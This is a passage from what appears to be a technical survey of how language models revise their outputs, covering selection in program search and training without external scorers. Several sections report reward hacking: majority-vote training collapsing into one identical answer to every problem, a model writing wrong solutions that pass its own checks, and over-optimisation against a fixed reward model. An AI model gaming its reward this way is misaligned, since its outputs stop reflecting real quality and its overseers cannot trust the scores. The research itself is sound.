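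They call the worst method random search, but it apparently didn't pick parents at random, since it never built on earlier work. Its poor result shows the value of accumulating improvements and seeing feedback, but is little evidence of how carefully a system needs to select. Comparing the other two methods is more informative about that, and the one with the less strict selection rule did better.

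Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an earlier program-search system. Their "no evolution" version also gave the model the same initial program each time. It did worse than the full system on both tasks they tried, which were finding faster ways to multiply matrices and fitting as many spheres as possible around a central one. This version also kept the evaluator to identify its best result, so the test compares building on scored programs with sampling many separate rewrites.

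ShinkaEvolve has another filter that doesn't depend on quality. It measures how similar each new program is to others in the same part of the archive, and can reject the program before running it if the similarity exceeds 0.95. Rejecting near-duplicates improved the packing results substantially, but having a language model judge borderline cases added only a little. A loop without a scorer could use the same filter to slow diversity loss, because recognising a repeated program doesn't require knowing whether it works.

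### Four ways to use the scores

Yoo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of selection rules in *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems*. They evolved prompts for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, and IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. They ran one 100-round search for each rule on each task, with the same starting prompt and models.

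| Parent selection | HotpotQA, correct answers (%) | IFBench score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best prompt | 64.0 | 65.9 |
| Prompts from a grid that keeps different types (MAP-Elites) | 66.7 | 69.5 |
| Prompts that do best on particular questions (Pareto frontier) | 64.3 | 69.2 |
| A set of prompts that solve different questions | 69.3 | 70.0 |

The rule in the last row builds its set one prompt at a time, always adding the prompt that solves the most questions not yet covered. It then picks a parent from the set with probability proportional to the square of the number of questions each prompt added. Suppose the best prompt solves six questions, a second solves five of those six, and a third solves three, two of them new. The set includes the first and third prompts but not the second, which adds no new questions. The first is picked with probability 36/40 and the third with probability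 4/40, so a prompt that solves fewer questions can still become a parent if it solves some that the others miss.

Greedy selection came last on both tasks, which agrees with the ShinkaEvolve result, but the differences are small for single runs. Yoo and colleagues also varied the exponent in the last rule on HotpotQA, and accuracy was 58.7% at 0.5, 66.0% at 1, 57.0% at 1.5 and 69.3% at 2. This 12-point range is more than twice the gap between the best and worst selection rules. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the exponent changes which prompts get repeated edits, which sends the search down different paths. But it is hard to see why 1.5 should be so much worse than both 1 and 2, and luck in individual searches is a simpler explanation.

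Their other experiments confirm that luck affects the results. On DABStep, a set of questions about payment data, two searches with identical settings produced agents that answered 137 and 114 of the 150 test questions correctly. Ranking the four selection rules reliably would take several searches with each. The comparison also didn't include a rule that selects at random, so it measures different uses of the scores but doesn't show what happens without them.

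### Good descendants from low-scoring parents

Strict filtering relies on the best-scoring candidate also being the best one to build on. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked afterwards whether this was true in a search for new RL algorithms. Their system started with GRPO and had a Gemini model propose changes. It trained a small Qwen model with each new algorithm and scored the result on six sets of mathematics problems. Across 64 algorithms, the best score rose from 47.8 to 52.5.

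The successive algorithms leading to the best one scored 47.8, 48.1, 44.2, 50.9 and 52.5, so a search that kept only improvements would have dropped the third. The system diagnosed that the third algorithm had weakened the signal from rare right answers, and the next version strengthened that signal.

The system selected three parents in each round. In 11 of 21 rounds, the parent with the strongest later descendant wasn't the one with the highest score. Picking one of the three at random would miss that parent in about 14 rounds, so the scores did slightly better than chance. When Xia and colleagues compared pairs of parents from the same round, the lower-scoring parent had the better descendant in 26 of 50 pairs, about what chance would give.

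All these parents had already passed a selection step based on their scores, their diversity and a prediction of how good their descendants would be. A low-scoring candidate usually needed another strength to be selected. The scores may therefore be a poor guide to differences among the chosen parents but still be useful for choosing parents from the whole archive. Xia and colleagues describe the evidence as retrospective and don't treat it as a controlled test.

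The scores are also noisy. Two of the six problem sets contain only 30 problems each but together make up 40% of the total score, so solving one more problem in either adds two thirds of a point. The third algorithm scored 3.9 points below its parent, and five problems from those two sets account for 3.3 of those points. The algorithm may not have been much worse than its parent, in which case a strict filter would have removed it largely by chance.

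In the DABStep searches, a filter did discard a useful change. The starting agent had an outdated instruction that listed only five of the thirty merchants in the data, and it could answer "Not Applicable" when asked about the others. The model corrected this mistake in two searches. In one, the correction survived because it also improved the agent's answer to the question the model had been assigned. In the other, the assigned question had nothing to do with merchants, so the filter rejected the corrected agent, and later versions inherited the mistake. The final agent answered 116 of the 150 test questions correctly in the first search and 99 in the second. The two searches also differed in how much history the model could see, so the lost correction is only one possible cause of the gap.

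### Why a weak reviser needs selection

A loop with a selector can make progress even if most revisions do harm. Suppose one rewrite in five raises a program's score by five points and the other four lower it by five. Without selection, the score falls by an average of three points per round. If the same model writes ten rewrites and the system keeps the best program, including the parent, the score cannot fall, and it has a 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, chance of rising.

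Selection can't make up for a model that almost never improves anything. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on eight tasks, including planning routes and writing rules for packing items into bins. Each search ran for 30 rounds of ten children and used the same selection rule, which drew parents from the best fifth of the candidates, with higher scorers more likely to be chosen.

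Two of the models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B, performed about equally well when asked directly for a route through 60 cities. In the search loop, Gemini kept finding shorter routes, while Mistral produced many new routes but improved little. Across all the models, the share of children that beat their parents predicted the final result better than the model's score without the loop. Models that produced more unusual candidates didn't do better overall.

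Zhang and colleagues then let a weaker reviser write some of the children. The models in each pair scored similarly outside the loop, but results on the routes and bin packing got steadily worse as the weaker reviser's share grew. This gives some support to the idea of training revision as a separate skill, although the paired models may also have differed in other ways. The measured success rate isn't enough to predict how a model would do without selection, because that also depends on how often its revisions make things worse and by how much.

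### Removing the search tree

The search procedure that Chen and colleagues kept for their instruction-writing model is a tree. Every version of the instructions is a node, and the next rewrite starts from the node with the highest value of

score + C × √(ln N / v),

where N is the number of rounds so far, v is the number of times the search has already chosen that node, and C sets how much the search favours less explored nodes. Suppose C is 0.1 and there have been ten rounds. A version with a score of 0.60 that the search has chosen nine times has a value of 0.65, while one with a score of 0.55 that it has chosen once has a value of 0.70. The search therefore goes back to the second version, much as ShinkaEvolve's rule turns to programs with few children.

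Removing the tree cut the untrained model's improvement on the database questions by about half. On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the gain fell from 3.6 points to 1.4. Even without the tree, the score is for the best instructions the evaluator found, so it does not show any later decline.

With the tree in place, the trained four-billion-weight model wrote instructions that scored 2.1 points higher than GPT-5's and 2.8 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's on the database questions. A small model can therefore learn to make better revisions than much larger models that lack this training.

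The trained model might depend less on the tree, though this is a guess without a test of that model. In training, it started from instructions written in earlier searches, and Chen and colleagues favoured the versions that scored furthest below the best in their own tree. The model therefore got a lot of practice at repairing bad instructions, a skill it would need if it always had to continue from the latest version.

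### Removing the tools

A model can also do part of the selection. In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a program, write tests for it, and revise the program after seeing the results. As in Zhuang and colleagues' loop, the model also writes the expected outputs, and a Python interpreter runs the tests. The loop stops when the program passes the tests or the loop reaches its turn limit.

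Training used the answers more directly. The reward for each revision was the change in the share of the real tests that the program passed. The reward for the model's own tests was the share that agreed with a known correct solution, and the system ran only those tests during training. After training there is no known solution, so the system has to treat every test as valid. This became much safer during training, as the share of correct tests rose from about 50% to nearly 90%.

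The stronger of the two trained models was trained on at most three turns but kept improving for 19. Its accuracy on LiveCodeBench was 36.9% after the first turn, 39.5% after the third and 42.4% after the nineteenth. The abstract of a later version of *ReVeal* reports improvement over more than 20 turns. Jin and colleagues found that revision fixed about a tenth of the wrong programs and broke fewer than one in 500 of the right ones. The stopping rule helps explain the low rate of breakage, because a right program that passes its own tests is not revised further.

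Their comparisons don't include the trained loop without the interpreter. The closest is a model trained by RL to write one program without tools, which reached 36.5%. The model trained in the loop had almost the same accuracy on its first turn, so its advantage came from later turns, when it had test results to work from. It is unknown whether it could have improved by reading its programs without running them. In Zhuang and colleagues' loop with untrained models, taking away the test runs removed most of the gain.

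Yoo and colleagues did remove tools, but from an untrained model. On DABStep, Claude Sonnet 5 revised an agent that answers questions about payments. One version of the system had to write each revision in a single reply, a second could inspect the files and query the database, and a third could also run the revised agent before submitting it. The resulting agents answered 47, 98 and 137 of the 150 test questions correctly. The 137 comes from the better of two searches with the third version. The other search produced an agent that answered 114 correctly, which would make the benefit of running the agent much smaller.

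The researchers repeated the comparison three times on a geometry problem, which was to place 13 points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The three versions had average scores of 0.0260, 0.0270 and 0.0307. In one search with single replies, about a quarter of the scored revisions made the program worse, compared with about one in eight when the model could inspect its work and 4% when it could also run it. The tools thus prevented many of the harmful revisions that a selector would otherwise have to filter out, before the program reached the evaluator. All three versions kept the evaluator in the outer search, so these results show how tools and selection work together.

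### Passing text on with no selection

Experiments modelled on the children's game of telephone remove selection completely. A model receives a text, writes a new version and passes only that version on. No step scores the versions or returns to an earlier one. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) asked models to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it, and tracked its length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity along the chain. These properties tended to drift towards particular values, which the researchers call attractors. This attraction was stronger when the instructions left the model more freedom, and stronger for toxicity than for length.

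Factual content also drifts. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate texts repeatedly between languages. Errors built up along the chain at a rate that depended on the languages and the chain's complexity. More careful prompting reduced these errors.

An attractor resembles the limit in the formula for repeated revision. But these models were neither told nor trained to improve the text. Their chains show how the effects of a model's habits can accumulate when nothing counteracts them. In a loop meant to improve answers without a selector, the prompt and the training have to counteract those habits. Where the habits favour a common mistake, each round can make the mistake more likely.

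## Training without an external scorer

The trained loops described so far all relied during training on a scorer outside the model, such as an answer key, unit tests or a stronger model. The strongest form of the question is whether a model can learn to improve its outputs without that scorer, using rewards it produces itself. Developers could then train on any problem, even ones nobody has solved. But the rewards would also depend on the model's habits, so training could reinforce a mistake the model already tends to make.

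### Three ways to make a reward

The first source of reward is agreement among the model's own answers. In *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program finds the most common final answer. Solutions with that answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Training then proceeds as it would with an answer key. Because the method needs no labels, it can train a model on the test questions it will then answer.

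The second source is confidence. Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), scores each solution by how sharply the model favoured some words over others while writing it:

reward = average over tokens of KL(U ‖ π),

where π is the model's probabilities for the next token and U gives every token the same probability. A related method, RENT, rewards low entropy, a measure of how spread out those probabilities are. Suppose there are only two possible words. If the model gives each a probability of 50%, Intuitor's reward is 0 and RENT's is −0.69. At 90% and 10%, the rewards rise to 0.51 and −0.33. Neither formula refers to the right answer, so a confident mistake earns as much as an equally confident correct solution.

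The third source is the model's own judgment. In the generator-verifier games of Qi and colleagues, the model writes several solutions and then, under a different prompt, judges each one several times. With a threshold of 60%, a solution with seven approvals out of ten counts as good, one with three counts as bad, and one with five is dropped because neither verdict reaches the threshold. The researchers pair good solutions with bad ones and train the model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the good solution in each pair relative to the bad one.

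### When five of eight agree on a mistake

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem. Five reach the same wrong answer, two reach the right one, and one reaches a different wrong answer. If GRPO rewards solutions for matching the majority answer, the five each get an advantage of +0.77 and the other three each get −1.29. Training therefore makes the common mistake more likely and the right answer less likely. With an answer key, the two right solutions would each have received +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58.

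He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. If p is the majority answer's share of the model's solutions, the best response to one round of voting changes the share to

p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The odds of the majority answer are multiplied by e^(1/β) each time. With β = 1, the wrong answer's share goes from 62.5% to 82%, 92% and then 97%, while the right answer's share falls from 25% to 12%, 5% and 2%. Real updates go only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that the model ends up giving only the first majority answer, provided that the majority never changes and every update raises its share.

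Taking more samples makes a majority vote more accurate only if the model's most likely answer is right. Suppose the model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote among nine solutions is right 73% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right 98% of the time. If the two probabilities are swapped, the votes are wrong 73% and 98% of the time. The tallies look the same in both cases, so they can't show which answer is right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish errors caused by unlucky small samples from errors caused by a bias in the majority itself. Their method reduces the harm from unlucky samples, but they say that the bias generally can't be identified without external supervision.

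### Why wrong votes often do little harm

The calculation treats each problem separately, but one update combines many problems and changes weights that all of them share. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) argues that this is why majority-vote training works better than the eight-solution example suggests. With typical batch sizes, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.

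The effect of the errors depends on whether they push the weights in the same direction. A hundred equal pushes add up to a hundred times one push if they share a direction, but only about ten times if their directions are unrelated. Wilson and colleagues found that the pushes from correct labels had a direction in common, while those from wrong votes had almost none. Over a batch of 256 problems, the errors mostly cancelled out.

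They also derive what happens if someone flips each correct label at random with probability ε. If r is the true reward, 0 or 1, the expected reward becomes

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r.

The constant ε acts as a baseline and drops out of the average update, which leaves the original update pointing the same way but smaller. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, it is 60% as large. When the researchers instead flipped about 20% by a rule, choosing the longest right solutions and the shortest wrong ones, the cosine between the corrupted and the correct update fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction. At 31% the cosine was slightly negative, so training would have moved the model away from right answers.

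For majority voting, the estimated cosine differed from 1 by no more than the margin of error on all five models tested. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. To a first approximation, the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

The two rewards led to different results. After 20 training steps, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on one attempt at MATH problems had risen by 23.7 points with voting and 26.2 points with an answer key. But the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers had risen by only 2.6 points with voting (from 74.7% to 77.2%), compared with 9.9 points with the key. Voting mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would have reached by voting. The researchers tracked the errors for nine steps, during which they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. This effect could become serious over hundreds of steps.

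### Early gains and later collapse

Longer runs go wrong. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each of three problem collections, using a majority vote among 32 solutions per problem. Accuracy on three separate competition sets roughly doubled at its peak with each collection. For two of the collections, the peak was about as high as when they trained with an answer key.

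The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training with the key eventually reached, and then fell sharply. By the end, the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. Giving one answer to everything makes every vote unanimous, which earns the highest possible reward. This strategy is also hard to escape, because all the advantages are zero when every vote is unanimous.

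He et al. tried to prevent the collapse with better training settings. They trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO, varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of solutions and the penalty for changing the model. Even with the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

The number of practice problems made a bigger difference. In runs of 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led the model to exploit the reward. He et al. suggest that a model can settle on an answer to each of a few dozen problems without changing much else, whereas training on a steady supply of new problems rewards a general habit of making its answers agree. Voting is therefore safer for adapting a model to a small test set than for long training on a large collection.

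Confidence rewards fail in other ways. One version rewards the probability of the whole solution, the product of its token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token solution has a probability of 35% and a hundred-token solution has a probability of 0.003%, so the model learned to write very short answers. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. Models trained with Intuitor's measure or majority voting declined more slowly.

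Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies. The first, stopping training at the peak, worked, but finding the peak required a set of labelled problems about 1% the size of the collection. The second, training only on the one-third of the problems with the clearest majorities, needed no labels and prevented collapse for three passes through the data. The third took all the votes from the original model before training began, so that the model couldn't change its own targets. This was stable and about as accurate as fresh voting at its best. Wilson and colleagues found that such fixed labels reproduce much less of the answer-key update than fresh votes do, so the more stable method may also learn more slowly.

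### Fewer different solutions

Majority voting can also damage a model before its accuracy falls. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B without labels on the 500 MATH problems and measured pass@1 and pass@16.

| pass@1, pass@16 (%) | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.4, 89.6 | 10.0, 32.4 | 5.5, 30.0 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 79.3, 83.2 | 10.0, 28.0 | 7.2, 29.9 |
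| EVOL-RL | 79.8, 93.8 | 19.0, 43.2 | 16.1, 41.9 |

After training with voting, the model solved more MATH problems on one attempt, but it also failed more of them on all sixteen attempts. The effect was extreme when the researchers trained it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Pass@1 and pass@16 on those problems were then both 16.7%, which means the model always solved five of them and never solved the other 25. Later votes couldn't correct the mistakes because the right answers no longer appeared in the samples.

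Their own method, EVOL-RL, adds a reward for novelty without letting it overrule the vote. It represents each solution's reasoning as a list of numbers and computes

u = 1 − ½ × (average similarity to its own group + highest similarity to any other solution),

where the groups are the solutions that agree with the majority and those that don't. After rescaling u to run from 0 to 1 within each group, the rewards are

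majority: 0.5 + 0.5u, and minority: −1 + 0.5u.

In the eight-solution example, the five wrong solutions would still get a reward of at least 0.5, and the two right ones would get at most −0.5. But the right ones would be penalized less if their reasoning is unusual. The method also rewards less predictable wording and lets rare successful solutions gain probability faster, so alternatives are more likely to survive until a later vote.

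Removing the novelty reward cut pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0% in the run shown in the table. When Zhou and colleagues trained on the AIME problems themselves, removing the reward for unpredictable wording lowered performance more than removing the novelty reward did. Both rewards encourage varied solutions, but neither indicates which solution is right. The AIME sets are small, but pass@16 also improved on MATH and on a set of science questions.

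### Does the reward teach anything?

The early gains may instead come from skill the model already had, which almost any reward would bring out. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH problems rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Similar rewards did little for models from other families. The Qwen model often reasoned in computer code, which helped it on these problems, and training made it do so more often.

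He et al. found something similar with a confidence reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on six problems, one at a time, where the solution with the highest reward was usually wrong. The model still began to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. In another test, they trained with majority-vote labels on 32 problems chosen so that almost every label was wrong. Accuracy on two competition sets still improved, though these labels can hardly have taught the model correct mathematics.

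Some replies to the random-reward result suggest contamination, meaning that Qwen models may have already seen the test problems. Others suggest that the training algorithm is responsible. In the simplest form of RL, the updates from a random reward average out to zero, but practical versions limit how far each update can change a probability, and that limit can favour outputs that were already likely.

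Wilson and colleagues give the best evidence that votes do more than this. In their measurements, the vote pointed in the same direction as the answer key on both Llama and Qwen models, while a random reward had no consistent direction. They also tracked 66 hard test problems on which the untrained model's majority answer was wrong. After 20 steps of training by vote on other problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. But they ran full training only on a Qwen model, so it is unclear how much of the gain other models would show.

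The two explanations are compatible, because training can bring out existing skills and still need a reward that favours the right ones. Bringing out existing skills would also be enough for some kinds of revision. Tsui's experiments with "Wait" showed that models can have an ability to correct errors but seldom use it, and a label-free reward might make them use it more often.

### Self-judging against an answer key

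Qi and colleagues measured how much a model loses by judging its own work. They used Knights and Knaves, puzzles about who is lying, because the solutions are certain and the difficulty grows with the number of people. All the methods used DPO, and within each row of the table they differ only in what judged the solutions.

| Gemma 3, four billion weights, accuracy (%) | Own verdicts | Answer key |
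|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Trained on puzzles with 2–3 people | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Then also on puzzles with 4–5 people | 44.8 | 53.3 |

Training with the model's own verdicts produced about 60% of the gain from training with the answer key. The verdicts helped less on the hardest puzzles, with six to eight people, where accuracy rose from 10.3% to 20.6% with the model's own verdicts and to 28.2% with the key. Repeating the first stage three times raised accuracy to 44.1%, and most of the gain came in the first round. Single-attempt accuracy improved, but pass@32 hardly changed, which fits the sharpening theory.

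Training with the model's own verdicts in the first stage and the answer key in the second gave 53.3% accuracy, the same as using the key in both. The opposite order gave 48.0% at best. Self-judging could therefore fully replace the key on the easy puzzles but not on the harder ones. A developer with few labels would do better to use them on hard problems late in training.

Qi and colleagues also let the model revise its rejected solutions in response to its own feedback, then paired each rejected solution with a revision that it approved. The four-billion-weight model reached 42.2% this way. The 12-billion-weight model rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, almost matching the 53.6% it reached when trained with an answer key. That comparison slightly favors self-judging, because the version trained with the key had no revised solutions to learn from. The smallest model, with one billion weights, gained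 nothing from revision and often turned right solutions into wrong ones.

Self-judging works best when checking is simple. One example comes from He and colleagues, who trained Qwen models on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Checking a combination takes only arithmetic, which is easier than searching for one. About 200 steps into training, the model's verdicts became less accurate as it learned to write wrong solutions that passed its own checks. Their accuracy then recovered, and the model kept getting better at the game. An instruction-tuned version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from above 60% to over 80% on Countdown, and it depended less on the wording of the judging prompt than the base version did.

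### Copying without a filter

When majority-vote training collapses, it is because the model has exploited its reward. "Model collapse" usually refers to a different process, in which each new model learns to imitate unfiltered text from the one before. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024. Rare content disappears first, and later models produce an increasingly narrow and distorted version of the original data.

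Chance alone can start the process. Suppose 1% of a model's proofs use an unusual method, and the next model trains on 100 of its proofs. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 uses the method. If none does, neither the next model nor any later one has an example to learn from. Small errors also build up, because each model trains on its predecessor's mistakes as if they were correct.

This collapse depends on discarding the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that the error stays bounded if each generation's text is added to the real data instead of replacing it, because every new model can then still learn the rare method. Feng and colleagues (2025) found that even an imperfect verifier can prevent the collapse. If a filter keeps right answers twice as often as wrong ones, the odds of a right answer double each round as long as the filter stays that accurate. Majority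 voting compounds in the same way, but it increases the odds of the most popular answer.

Shafayat and colleagues caution that we don't yet know how far findings about imitation apply to RL, where the model doesn't learn to copy all its outputs. But a source of information that the model can't change is a remedy for both wrong votes and collapsed imitation.

### What "zero data" methods keep

Several recent methods have the model write its own practice problems too. In R-Zero, one copy of the model proposes problems and another solves them (He et al.). The proposer's reward is highest when the solver is about 50% confident, and the solver learns from majority votes.

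Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, replace the vote with hints, so that the method also works for open-ended requests. The proposer writes a request q and a hint h. The solver first answers without the hint, giving the answer a, and the proposer's reward is mainly

δ = average over tokens of [ log π(a | q) − log π(a | q, h) ].

If a word has a probability of 50% without the hint and 25% with it, it contributes 0.69. The solver then writes a second answer with the hint, and DPO trains the solver to prefer that answer.

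But δ measures how much a hint changes the model's assessment of its answer, and a misleading hint can change it as much as a helpful one. Huang and colleagues' proof of improvement assumes that the hinted answers are better in most cases, but the training loop doesn't check this. They also discard the half of the pairs with the highest δ, partly because some hints may give away the answer.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSER*, have the model write questions and reference answers from textbook passages. The question writer's reward is

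s = cosine(update that improves results on 800 labelled questions, update from the new question).

INFUSER gives a question a high reward if practising on it would move the solver's weights in a direction that improves its answers to the labelled questions. The solver never trains directly on the labelled questions, but their answers determine which questions it practises on. INFUSER therefore still uses an answer key as a scorer during training, though indirectly.

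In Li, Xin and colleagues' *EVOLM* (2026), the model writes a rubric, a list of criteria for judging answers to a particular request, and a smaller model with fixed weights applies it. The rubric receives a reward when it leads the smaller model to prefer the better of two answers. To obtain such pairs without labels, the method can pair an earlier answer with one from later in training and treat the later one as better. If training makes the answers worse, this would reward rubrics that favor the worse answers.

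| Method | Practice problems | Reward for answers | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | written by the model | majority vote | a program that compares final answers |
| G-Zero | written by the model | preference for answers written with a hint | a list of task types and hand-written filters |
| INFUSER | written by the model from textbooks | match with the model's reference answer | 12,260 textbook passages and 800 labelled questions |
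| EVOLM | existing collection | judge's score under the model's rubric | about 271,000 prompts and a judge with 1.7 billion weights |

All four also start from a model that learned from human text, and sometimes from labelled data as well.

INFUSER uses the most outside information about right answers and has the clearest gains. It raised Qwen3-8B's average over four tests of general reasoning from 34.4% to 40.6%, while R-Zero reached 37.1% on the same tests. The methods differ in many ways, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. In Huang and colleagues' tests, R-Zero raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 10.4% to 14.9% but lowered a Llama model's scores on all seven measures. This fits the suspicion that some label-free gains depend on skills particular to Qwen. G-Zero's average gains over two rounds were 1.5 points for Qwen and 1.1 for Llama.

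EVOLM shows that an outside scorer isn't always better. An eight-billion-weight Qwen model averaged 69.3% over twelve tests after training with EVOLM's trained rubrics, 67.5% with rubrics that the same model wrote without training, and 59.7% with a leading reward model in place of the rubrics. Yet on a standard test of picking the better response, that reward model was right 86.4% of the time and the trained rubrics 46.0%. Li and colleagues attribute the reward model's poor training result to over-optimisation, in which the model being trained learns to exploit a scorer that never changes.

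The rubrics also became more specific with training. In one mathematics example, the rubric put 80% of the weight on whether the response gave a maximum area of 144. The model had in effect written its own answer key. This helps when the model's expected answer is right, but otherwise the rubric rewards a wrong answer, as majority voting does when the majority is wrong.

### Tasks with no checker

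The case for removing the training scorer is strongest for tasks such as essays and advice, which have no answer key, but there is also the least evidence that this works for them. Majority voting doesn't apply directly because no two essays are the same. The model's confidence can be used to score any text, but this favours predictable writing.

Self-judging gives small gains. Qi and colleagues trained the four-billion-parameter Gemma model on 20,000 prompts, including requests for proofs or scientific explanations. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH problems and from 84.5% to 87.4% on problems about tables, but fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on grade-school mathematics. The researchers suspect that the model couldn't reliably tell a plausible but flawed argument from a sound one.

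G-Zero and EVOLM were built for open-ended work, but their results on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, are mixed. After two rounds of G-Zero, the Llama model's score rose from 24.1% to 27.9% and the Qwen model's fell from 8.9% to 8.5%. With EVOLM, trained rubrics led to a lower score than untrained ones, 42.2% compared with 45.9%. The trained rubrics produced a higher overall average, but programming contributed most to that gain, and tests could have supplied the reward there. Another language model judges the responses in AlpacaEval, so the scores may partly reflect what such models tend to rate highly.

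These experiments also test a model's answers to a single prompt, mostly on one attempt. Qi and colleagues used revision to produce training pairs but then measured first answers. None of the experiments trains a model without an outside scorer and then runs it in a loop with no selector, which would test the full question.

Majority voting would need changes before it could train a model to revise its own answers. If the prompt contains a wrong answer and the model writes eight revisions that all copy it, the vote is unanimous and every revision earns the full reward. Voting would therefore reward the behaviour collapse that SCoRe was designed to prevent. Taking the vote across revisions of several different first answers would remove the reward for copying, but a mistake shared by most of the first answers would still win the vote.
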